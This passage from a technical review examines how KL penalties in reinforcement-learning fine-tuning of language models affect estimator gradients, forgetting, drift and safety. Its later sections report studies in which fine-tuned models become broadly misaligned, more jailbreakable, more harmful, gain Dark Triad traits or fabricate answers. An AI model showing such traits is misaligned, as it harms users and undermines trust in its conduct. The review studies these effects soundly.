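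*A Comedy of Estimators* found a clearer benefit with samples that were further out of date. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same competition problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, with an asynchrony level of 10, compared with a maximum of 4 in *Tmax*. Training was unstable in both cases without a penalty, but two of the four ways of computing the penalty made it stable with β at only 0.005. The results may differ from those in *Tmax* because the delay was greater, or because *Tmax* already used DPPO, which directly limits drift from the sampling policy.

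### The k1 and k3 estimators

Practitioners call the plain log ratio k1 and GRPO's estimator k3. With u again standing for the reference probability divided by the policy probability,

$$k_1=-\ln u,\qquad k_3=u-1-\ln u$$

Both estimators average to the correct KL divergence on tokens sampled from the policy. But an optimiser uses their gradients, which can be wrong even when the average is right.

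Developers also have to choose where to put the estimate. If they put it in the reward, the code treats it as a fixed number and subtracts β times that number from the score, so the optimiser makes tokens with a high estimate less likely. If they put it in the loss, the code differentiates the formula itself and adjusts the policy to lower the estimate on the tokens already sampled. The full gradient needs both parts, because a change in the policy alters which tokens appear as well as the estimate for each one:

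$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla\ln\pi]}_{\text{in the reward}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]}_{\text{in the loss}}$$

Suppose the model can write either "Wait" or something else at a single position, and the reference gives "Wait" a probability of 10% while the policy gives it 40%.

| | "Wait" | Anything else | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
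| k1 | 1.386 | −0.405 | 0.311 |
| k3 | 0.636 | 0.095 | 0.311 |

The gradients differ even though the averages agree. The next table gives the expected gradient with respect to the log-odds of "Wait", first for this policy and then for one that has almost stopped writing the word. A positive number means the penalty makes "Wait" less likely, and a negative number means more likely.

| | Policy at 40%, reference at 10% | Policy at 1%, reference at 10% |
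|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.430 | −0.024 |
| k1 in the reward | 0.430 | −0.024 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the reward | 0.130 | 0.066 |
| k3 in the loss | 0.300 | −0.090 |

Only k1 in the reward is right in both columns. Putting k1 in the loss has no effect on average and adds noise. Putting k3 in the reward can push the policy the wrong way. In the second column, "Wait" has become too rare, so its k3 value is large, about 6.7. Each appearance of the word therefore incurs a large penalty, and the optimiser makes it rarer still, which increases k3 further.

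GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which pushes in the right direction but by the wrong amount, about 30% too little in the first column and nearly four times too much in the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* shows that this happens because the expected gradient is that of the KL divergence measured the other way, from the reference to the policy, at each token. The usual code therefore penalizes the policy much less than intended when it takes up something the reference rarely does. If the reference gave "Wait" a probability of 0.1% and the policy gave it 40%, the exact gradient would be 1.56, but k3 in the loss would give only 0.40. The same would apply to the opening words of a character that the reference model almost never writes.

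This error can also make a weak penalty reduce accuracy more than the theory predicts. Suppose one token decides whether an answer is correct, the reference model gets it right 20% of the time, and β is 0.04. With the exact penalty, the optimal policy would give about one wrong answer in 18 billion. With k3 in the loss, the reward and the penalty balance when about 3% of answers are wrong, or about 0.1% if the algorithm divides rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

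### Effects of the estimators on training

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four combinations on language models, and the results largely match the example. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, some runs behaved as if there were no penalty and others became unstable; instability was more common with Llama than with Qwen. When the Qwen model received four updates per batch, training with k1 in the loss collapsed at every β.

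The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward gave better models than GRPO's k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, after 250 steps, the relative improvements were:

| Model | Two mathematics tests | College physics, chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

A further experiment put the estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for either formula. After 150 steps at β = 0.1, both versions also beat k3 in the loss alone. So how a developer codes the penalty affects accuracy even at the same β. It is less clear why the gain appears mainly in science for one model and mainly in mathematics for the other, and the measurements of entropy and divergence in *A Comedy of Estimators* don't explain it.

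### The missing weight in GRPO

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, identify the importance weight missing from GRPO's penalty, which DeepSeek later added in *DeepSeek-V3.2*:

$$w_t\,k_{3,t},\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Without the weight, as the 2025 version of the paper explains, the gradient is in general not that of the intended objective.

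The weight matters even on the first update after sampling, when the policy and the snapshot are identical. It then equals 1, but it still has a gradient, because the numerator changes with the policy. By the product rule,

$$\nabla(w_t k_{3,t})=k_{3,t}\,\nabla\ln\pi_\theta+\nabla k_{3,t}\qquad\text{when } w_t=1$$

These are the two parts of the full gradient. In the "Wait" example they are 0.130 and 0.300, which add up to the correct 0.430. Sampling fresh responses for every update therefore doesn't fix GRPO's penalty.

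The weighted version is still correct only for each token taken separately. It penalises a token for its own divergence, but not for causing later tokens to diverge. With k1 in the reward, the total for the whole response affects every token, so an opening that leads to pages of unfamiliar text is penalised for those pages too.

Zhang and colleagues built an algorithm, Regularized Policy Gradient (RPG), around a corrected KL term. On AIME 2024 and 2025, its best version beat DAPO, which has no KL penalty, by up to 6 percentage points. But RPG also limits importance weights differently and periodically updates the reference model. Either change could account for some or all of the gain, so the comparison doesn't show that a correct penalty is better than none.

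### Why the comparisons disagree

| Comparison | Starting model | β | Training | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B base | Not stated | Fresh samples | Slower learning, lower accuracy |
| Skywork-OR1 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Not in the survey | Not in the survey | Accuracy levelled off |
| Hong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct | Not stated | 20,000 questions | Lower peak, no late decline, better general scores |
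| *A Comedy of Estimators* | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.05–1 | 250 steps, fresh samples | Accuracy fell as β rose |
| *A Comedy of Estimators* | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.005 | Up to 350 steps, old samples | Stable if computed suitably |
| Ivison and colleagues | Qwen 3.5 | Small | Up to four steps out of date | Milder collapse, lower reward |

Run length explains part of the disagreement. If Hong and colleagues had stopped their experiment early, they would have concluded that the penalty only did harm. But run length can't be the whole explanation, because Hu and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model without a penalty for more than 1,000 steps, and its accuracy kept rising.

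The starting model probably matters too. Hong and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned model, which had general skills that their training questions may not have exercised. Hu and colleagues started from base models, which had fewer such skills to lose. Their finished 32-billion-parameter model scored 84.9% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 83.3% for its base model. There was no penalised run at that size for comparison, but training without a penalty evidently didn't damage the model's general knowledge.

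Many of these experiments probably didn't test a correct penalty. Hong and colleagues used GRPO's objective, which puts the penalty in the loss, and Skywork-OR1 put it there too. Ivison and colleagues built on the open-instruct code library, which according to Lambert now applies its penalty directly in the loss. All three results may therefore partly reflect the gradient errors described above.

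Hu and colleagues are the main exception, because they put the penalty in the reward in one run. They don't name the estimator, but if they used the plain log ratio, as early RLHF work did, the gradient was correct. That run still did worse than the one with no penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, too, accuracy fell as β rose even with k1 in the reward. So a fairly strong penalty toward the initial model probably lowers mathematics accuracy even when it is implemented correctly. A correct penalty with β near 0.001 may do very little harm when training on fresh samples, but none of these experiments clearly tests that.

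Some researchers still leave out the penalty by default. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) repeats ByteDance's argument about moving far from the initial model and includes a KL-regularised version only as a baseline.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these comparisons measures persona. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, questions about images, and terminal tasks, and nearly all of them score only whether the answer is right or the task is complete. A model could become colder, more flattering or less willing to admit mistakes without scoring lower on any of them. Hong and colleagues found an advantage for the penalty on general benchmarks, but those test knowledge and image understanding, not how the model treats the user.

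The stability results don't show whether a model's manner changed either. A collapse in reward is easy to see on a training chart, but a model's manner can change gradually without affecting the reward. To look for such a change, researchers could give the same ordinary conversations to the penalised and unpenalised models from any of these experiments, with the starting model as a control. They would need to compare models with similar accuracy, because a penalty that stops a model from learning will also tend to leave its character unchanged.

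## Controlled comparisons: how far a model drifts and what it forgets

Dymetman warns that training with β at 0 risks catastrophic forgetting. But the model still learns from its own responses, and several experiments suggest that this alone keeps it fairly close to its starting point in many runs. The evidence is good for short runs on one task and weaker for long ones.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

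Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and using software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models under different settings, some with supervised fine-tuning and some with reinforcement learning that used a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks unrelated to the training tasks, covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

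Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on old skills nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new skill only by losing old ones, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy version that they could train to convergence hundreds of times. A small network first learned from 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing. On the digits it only had to get odd or even right, so any even label was correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The results from every training method fell on one curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting network on the digit images, with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Lambert's lecture quotes this figure, but it is for the toy network, and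 the R² for the language models was 0.71.

These fits use the divergence from the starting model to the trained one, while the KL penalty uses the reverse. The reverse divergence fit almost as well in the toy setting, at 0.93. Measures of weight change reached only 0.34 to 0.58.

### Why a model's own samples keep it close

Suppose the starting network looks at a 4 and answers "4" with probability 0.45, "0" with probability 0.05, and some odd digit the rest of the time. These numbers are invented. Here are two policies that are both right 98% of the time:

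| | "4" | "0" | Odd digit | KL, start to policy | KL, policy to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps the old proportions | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.02 | 1.27 | 0.60 |
| Nearly always "0" | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 2.86 | 2.71 |

In 100 samples from the starting network, about 45 are "4" and 5 are "0". Reinforcement learning rewards both answers, so the reward doesn't favour switching from "4" to "0", and most of the upward updates go to "4". Supervised fine-tuning trains the network towards whatever labels are in the dataset. One of the toy datasets labelled every even digit "0", which pulls the network towards the last row.

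Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training without a penalty converges to the correct policy closest to the start, which here would be a perfectly accurate version of the second row. The proof assumes that each update fits the rewarded samples almost perfectly, whereas ordinary training takes small gradient steps. It also assumes a family of policies with a geometry that, as they acknowledge, neural networks don't generally have. If the network had one adjustable score per answer and followed the exact gradient of its success rate, it would reach 98% success with a probability of about 0.963 on "4" and 0.017 on "0". That policy is 1.32 nats from the start in the first direction, barely more than the 1.27 in the table. Yet the ratio of "4" to "0" has risen from 9 to about 57, which is the widening lead that Lochab and colleagues described. So a run can stay close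 to the starting model in KL and still lose a habit that the model showed only occasionally.

A second difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is that reinforcement learning also trains the model against wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of the two differences by comparing four training objectives on the chemistry task. GRPO and a variant that learned only from the model's correct samples behaved alike. A method that used wrong answers as negative examples, but took all its responses from outside the model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The difference in behavior therefore comes from on-policy data.

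The effect doesn't require reinforcement learning, though. In the toy experiment, supervised training caused even less forgetting than GRPO when the labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to the starting network's outputs.

### One mode or several

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, multiple-choice knowledge questions and the number puzzle Countdown. Training on Countdown with GRPO raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the puzzle by 60.4 points and slightly raised its average score on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised its Countdown accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average score on other tasks by 36.4 points.

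These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, so Chen and colleagues repeated them without it (β = 0). The balance of learning and forgetting stayed similar for every model and task except the Llama models trained on instruction following. This is the most direct test here of whether the penalty prevents forgetting, but the runs were short, at two passes over 10,000 to 13,000 prompts.

With supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers, the model still forgot a lot when it had generated all the answers before training. When it generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. The answers evidently need to come from a fairly recent version of the model.

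The result is surprising because the directions of the KL divergence suggest that reinforcement learning would cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the divergence from the target distribution to the policy, which penalises the policy for missing any behaviour in the target distribution. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence from the policy to the tilted distribution, which lets the policy settle on one mode (a peak in the distribution) and ignore the rest.

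Chen and colleagues tested this intuition with bell curves, one representing old knowledge and another the new task. The intuition was right when the policy was a single bell curve. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new task, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge under the reinforcement-learning objective and 0.64 under the supervised one. In another test, the policy started with two peaks, one on the old knowledge and one somewhere near the new task. Under reinforcement learning, samples from the second peak moved that peak towards the new task and hardly affected the first. Supervised training had to raise the probability where the policy had almost none, so it stretched the second peak and then took weight from the first, losing 0.12 of the old overlap. When the new task was further away, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting.

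It is less clear whether this explains training at β = 0. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement-learning-style updates barely disturb a well-separated old mode, but only if the target explicitly retains the old behaviour. Without a penalty, there is no tilted distribution to serve as that target. Lambert has the same reservation about the KL identity, though he still expects on-policy sampling to limit how far the model drifts.

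The two-peak case gives reason to hope that a persona will be preserved only if conversation and mathematics are separate peaks. If one internal setting controls the model's manner in both, the single-peak case may be the better guide, and reinforcement learning did slightly worse in that case.

### Where distance fails as a predictor

Across all of Chen and colleagues' small-model runs, the correlation between forgetting and KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.52. Some of the exceptions are large:

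| Run | KL, start to policy | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, GRPO on Countdown | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Llama 1B, outside answers on MMLU | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B, own initial answers on MMLU | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own initial answers on MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO on MMLU | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Some of this may be because different tasks need different amounts of movement. That can't explain the two supervised Llama runs on MMLU, where the model that moved less forgot more. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a small experiment that used another measure of drift. Two models drifted almost equally far, but one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

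In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) raise a more serious challenge about the role of on-policy data. They point out that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the samples. To isolate it, they trained small student models to imitate larger teachers, changing only which model wrote the responses. The learning rate affected average scores on unrelated benchmarks much more than whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses. At a learning rate of 0.00001, those scores changed by at most 1.3 points, while at 0.00005 they fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

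This was distillation, where the teacher supplies a full distribution over every next token, and the model learned the task well even at a low learning rate. Chen and colleagues' supervised runs also forgot less at a low learning rate, but they never reached the same accuracy, even with more passes. So on-policy data may matter mainly when the training signal is sparse, as with pass/fail rewards. A developer who drops the KL penalty should still treat the learning rate as part of what limits drift.

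### Low-rank adapters as a restraint

LoRA may also limit how far a model drifts. To each weight matrix it adds an adapter, the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is the adapter's rank. A rank-16 adapter for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 4.2 million, and it can change the layer's output in only 16 independent directions.

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper published by Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether this limit can replace the penalty. They derived an upper bound on KL divergence that grows with rank, but the bound is for a single-layer classifier, and they offer it as intuition only. They trained three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, at six ranks from 4 to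 128. Divergence grew with rank in all three. At ranks of 64 and above, the models drifted about ten times as far as at ranks of 16 and below.

Removing a KL penalty of β = 0.05 changed average accuracy on three benchmarks by −0.7 to +2.2 points. These changes are well within the noise, since one model's scores on a single benchmark ranged from 25.3% to 34.9% across ranks with the penalty on.

The most informative test compared rank 16 with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B:

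| | Divergence from the start | Final reward without penalty | Final reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 16 | About a tenth of full fine-tuning's | Just below 4 | Just below 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | Higher | 0 | 3 |

The penalty lowered divergence only modestly in either case, so the adapter restrained the model more than the penalty did. The adapter also prevented a collapse that full fine-tuning avoided only with a penalty. But each result comes from one random seed and 300 steps, and Rottman and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. Larger models have trained for far longer without a penalty, so the full fine-tuning run may have collapsed this quickly because its learning rate was too high.

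A low-rank adapter also acts on every input the model receives, so the change isn't confined to the training prompts. Even a rank-1 adapter could in principle push a model along the assistant-like direction that Lu and colleagues found.

### Longer runs and sequences of tasks

Lambert shows public training logs from a longer run at β = 0, in which OLMo-2-7B, an open base model, went straight into GRPO with no supervised fine-tuning. Over about a million sampled responses, the reward climbed while the logged KL divergence, in his words, "rises and then wanders", which he calls a healthy shape. The divergence stopped growing even without a penalty, but a policy can keep changing while staying the same distance from where it began.

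Other long runs seem to have caused more forgetting. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that open reasoning models have become worse at core capabilities such as visual perception and faithfulness, and that prolonged training without regularisation risks such losses. Hong and colleagues' model trained without the penalty also did worse on general multimodal benchmarks. In robotics, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that combining on-policy learning, a large pretrained model and LoRA prevented forgetting, but removing any one of them brought it back.

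Some losses occur on the training task itself. *MCPO* (2026) describes models getting worse at problems they had mastered. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove that the main objectives for verifiable rewards gradually concentrate probability on a single strategy, and argue that this eventually destroys accuracy. In their experiments on recent competition problems, every baseline method collapsed late in training. A short experiment would not show this collapse, because a model can concentrate on fewer strategies for a long time before its score drops.

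Long training doesn't always do such damage. Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model gained slightly on MMLU over more than 1,000 steps. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports mixed results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of that test, after reinforcement learning on several tasks at once. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 2.6 points, while an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 4.6 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS lost 5.1.

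*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies underestimated forgetting. Some tested models on old benchmarks that they had probably seen in pretraining, and others trained on only one narrow task. The paper's experiments trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, from medical images to financial charts. With reinforcement learning, the models forgot the earlier tasks badly. GRPO's KL penalty didn't prevent this, and it made the new tasks harder to learn.

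Their explanation is that the penalty covers only the current task's prompts, while forgetting happens on the earlier ones. They prove that the average reward on an old task can fall by at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where B is the range of the reward, H the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average KL divergence per token from the old policy to the new one, measured on the old task's prompts. With a 0-or-1 reward and 1,000 tokens, guaranteeing a loss of no more than 10 points requires a divergence of at most 0.00002 nats per token. The real loss may be far smaller than the bound, but the same divergence on new prompts would guarantee nothing about the old task.

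Shenfeld and colleagues could predict forgetting from divergence on the new task alone, which seems to contradict this. But they found that correlation among models trained on the same task from the same starting model, and they say they don't know what causes it. Their result can hold in those conditions even if a small divergence on mathematics prompts doesn't safeguard the model's behavior elsewhere.

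### Skills and character

These studies mostly measure whether a model retains its skills rather than its character. Chen and colleagues come closest to testing ordinary conversation. They use AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training and between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning, depending on which of the three tasks it was trained on. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 36.5% to between 34.6% and 36.0%. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, both models won less than 1%.

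These models could clearly still hold a conversation after reinforcement learning. But their standard GRPO setup included the KL penalty, so the result doesn't show what happens without it (β = 0). Win rates also don't distinguish a warm assistant from a curt one if the judge likes their answers equally well.

The KL figures put some limit on how much a persona can have changed on the training task. Suppose a chat model starts out writing 99% of its responses as the Assistant, and each response shows which persona wrote it. After GRPO on MMLU, the small Qwen model had moved 0.4 nats from its starting point, so at least 64% of its responses to MMLU questions must still come from the Assistant. The Llama model trained on Countdown moved 70.6 nats, which is enough for almost any change in persona. Neither figure limits how much the persona can have changed in conversations outside the task.

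Shenfeld and colleagues looked beyond the training task in one experiment. They gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the starting model and to trained models, and compared which paragraphs each model represented internally as similar. On a scale where 1 means identical, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning scored 0.56, at similar accuracy on the new task. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can leave most of a model's internal organisation unchanged, even on unrelated text. It is weaker evidence about character, because a model could represent an encyclopedia paragraph almost as before and still answer an upset user differently.

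## Behavioural tests: safety and character after reinforcement learning

No one appears to have published a large-scale reasoning run that tests how the KL penalty affects a model's persona. The direct evidence comes from smaller experiments. Most of those that vary the penalty use supervised fine-tuning, while the reinforcement-learning experiments usually use only one penalty setting.

### Experiments that vary the penalty

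In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models on mathematics or programming. They then tested 15 aspects of behaviour, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and a stated preference for power. For two of the models they repeated the supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty toward the starting model:

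| β | Scores that shifted | Scores that stayed equivalent | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 of 112 | 33 of 112 | 4.68 |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 4.26 |
| 0.1 | 27 | 35 | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 46 | 2.29 |

"Equivalent" means a statistical test ruled out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. The remaining scores were too noisy to classify.

The penalty was applied only to mathematics and programming data, but it also reduced changes on unrelated tests. So the protection that Kaczér and colleagues found with harmful training data can extend to harmless data. The penalty also reversed some improvements, since it restrains good and bad changes alike. But reinforcement learning usually causes less drift than supervised fine-tuning, so a penalty may have less to prevent.

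Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, come closer to measuring character. They fine-tuned models with low-rank adapters under six training objectives and gave them a questionnaire on the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's agreement with these traits, but the increase was clear only after 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. With a KL penalty of β = 0.001, they found no measurable change at any training length.

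Such a weak penalty had a surprisingly large effect. This may be partly because the penalised model also learned the task more slowly, but Vennemeyer and colleagues did not vary β to check. (The paper's formula subtracts the penalty from a loss, which would reward divergence, so it is presumably a misprint.) The results are less favourable on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. Averaged over all training lengths, attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time against the penalised model and 8.5% against the ordinary fine-tuned one, even though Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the penalty as limiting the growth of this vulnerability.

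A stronger penalty can cost a lot of accuracy. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) studies how a model acquires a trait from a teacher through supervised training on the teacher's outputs. One of its experiments varied the KL weight and counted malicious responses:

| Training | Misaligned responses (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.6 | 99.9 |
| KL weight 0.5 | 26.3 | 99.2 |
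| KL weight 1 | 20.1 | 96.4 |
| KL weight 2 | 9.9 | 91.1 |
| KL weight 5 | 3.6 | 87.6 |
| Penalty on one internal direction | 6.5 | 99.9 |

The last row comes from a penalty that applies only when the model's activations move too far along a direction associated with the trait. It removed most of the malicious responses without reducing accuracy. A KL penalty applies to every change in the output distribution, so suppressing one trait with it also suppresses a good deal of ordinary learning. The activation penalty works only if the developer knows in advance which trait to target.

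Few reinforcement-learning studies vary β and measure safety. One that does is *Safety Instincts* (2025), which rewarded a model for confident answers on the theory that its safe responses are the confident ones. The defence success rate reached 93.6% at β = 0.01 and 98.3% at β = 0.005. This training was meant to make the model safer, so a stronger penalty held the model closer to a less safe starting point.

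Kaczér and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison, though on a small scale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with GRPO, and it reached 90.7% accuracy without the KL penalty (β = 0) and 87.7% with it (β = 0.1). They reported only accuracy for these runs, so the runs don't show whether the two models also differed in character.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

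Kaczér and colleagues report that in the experiments by Soligo and colleagues (2026), a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment only while it applied. Soligo and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to the fact that becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming bad only at, say, medical advice, and is a more stable solution. On that account, a penalty can hold a model in the narrow solution while it applies, but the general solution remains easier to reach.

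In their summary, Kaczér and colleagues don't specify which prompts Soligo and colleagues used for the KL term, and the interpretation of the result depends on them. If the penalty covered the harmful training examples, it discouraged both the narrow habit and the broad one. If it covered unrelated conversations, the model could learn the narrow habit freely while the penalty directly constrained its behaviour elsewhere.

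Kaczér and colleagues used the training examples for their own penalty, and their results show both effects. These figures are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one run per setting:

| Training data | Broad misalignment, no penalty → penalty (%) | Narrow misalignment, no penalty → penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.4 | 51.6 → 25.7 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 → 2.2 | 22.7 → 8.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 → 1.6 | 51.7 → 35.8 |
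| Bad security advice | 26.3 → 2.0 | 16.8 → 6.6 |

The penalty cut the broad effect by at least 90% in every case and the narrow effect by 31 to 62%. That suits a developer who wants neither effect, but it suits a developer of reasoning models less well, because the narrow effect is then the new skill the model is being trained to learn. Such a developer could compute the KL term on ordinary conversations as well as on mathematics, which would protect the persona where users encounter it and leave the model's behaviour on mathematics freer to change.

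If the finding about fragility generalises, recipes that use a penalty in an early stage and drop it later gain no lasting protection from it. But the data in these experiments kept pushing the model towards bad behaviour after the penalty ended, and correct mathematics solutions may not do that.

### Safety before and after verifiable-reward training

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, make the best-known claim that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserves safety. They gave harmful requests from five benchmarks to models before and after training, and a classifier judged how many answers were harmful. The share of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points when pooled over all the models trained by reinforcement learning, but rose by 24.8 points for two models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning.

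The starting models differ in ways the pooled average doesn't show. The table gives the share of harmful answers on BeaverTails, which has 1,000 requests and is by far the largest of the five benchmarks.

| Starting model | Training | β | Harmful before (%) | Harmful after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 0.0001 | 62.6 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | Mathematics, GRPO (released model) | Not stated | 62.6 | 52.6 |
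| Qwen2.5-7B base | Mathematics, GRPO (released model) | Not stated | 26.1 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 0.0001 | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO (released model) | Not stated | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 0.001 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | None | 9.9 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | None | 9.9 | 27.5 |

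The large improvements come from a base model that had few guardrails to lose. All three instruction-tuned models, which started with a finished Assistant persona, gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rise is nearly four standard errors if we treat the two measurements as independent. But that model changed little on the other four benchmarks, and the rise is small compared with the change in the supervised models.

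Cho and colleagues penalised divergence from the starting model in all their own runs, but only weakly. At β = 0.0001, the 1/β limit on useful divergence is 10,000 nats, which is too high to constrain training in practice. Their 7-billion-parameter runs are therefore close to a test of unpenalised training, and those runs mostly preserved the starting model's refusals.

The test replaced the models' usual chat formatting with a bare user line and an assistant line that began "Let's think step by step". A chat model plays the Assistant persona less reliably outside its usual format, so the results may not reflect how the models treat real users, either before or after training.

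Elcock and colleagues looked at more kinds of behaviour and used matched training data. Across their four models and 15 measures, GRPO changed the average score by 1.53 points and supervised fine-tuning by 4.96. Only 3 of the 60 scores clearly shifted under GRPO, compared with 18 under supervised fine-tuning. The three GRPO shifts were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted more jailbreaks and endorsed fewer stereotypes after training, but more often made up answers about things that don't exist. Each score is an average over the mathematics and programming runs, so opposite changes in the two could have cancelled out.

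They describe their GRPO training as KL-anchored, and the three methods they compare don't include GRPO without a penalty. The small drift could therefore come from the penalty or from on-policy data. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of their short runs. This favours on-policy data as the explanation, but they measured skills rather than safety or character.

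### The bound on safety drift

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for safety to survive. In their model, a response follows one of several paths, and path r has a fixed probability g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed probability s(r) of being safe. Training changes how often the model takes each path. Tilting multiplies each path's probability by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), so the average safety changes by

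$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[w]}$$

The paper states this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but its derivation gives an equality. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

This conclusion depends entirely on independence. Suppose the reference model takes two paths equally often, a safe one that succeeds 60% of the time and an unsafe one that succeeds 61% of the time. At β = 0.001, the value in the 32-billion-parameter run, the optimum favours the unsafe path by about 22,000 to 1. As in the contest-coach problem, when training can only choose among fixed characters, a small β turns a tiny advantage into a near-certain choice.

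For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues prove a second bound:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[s]\right|\le\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^{*}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

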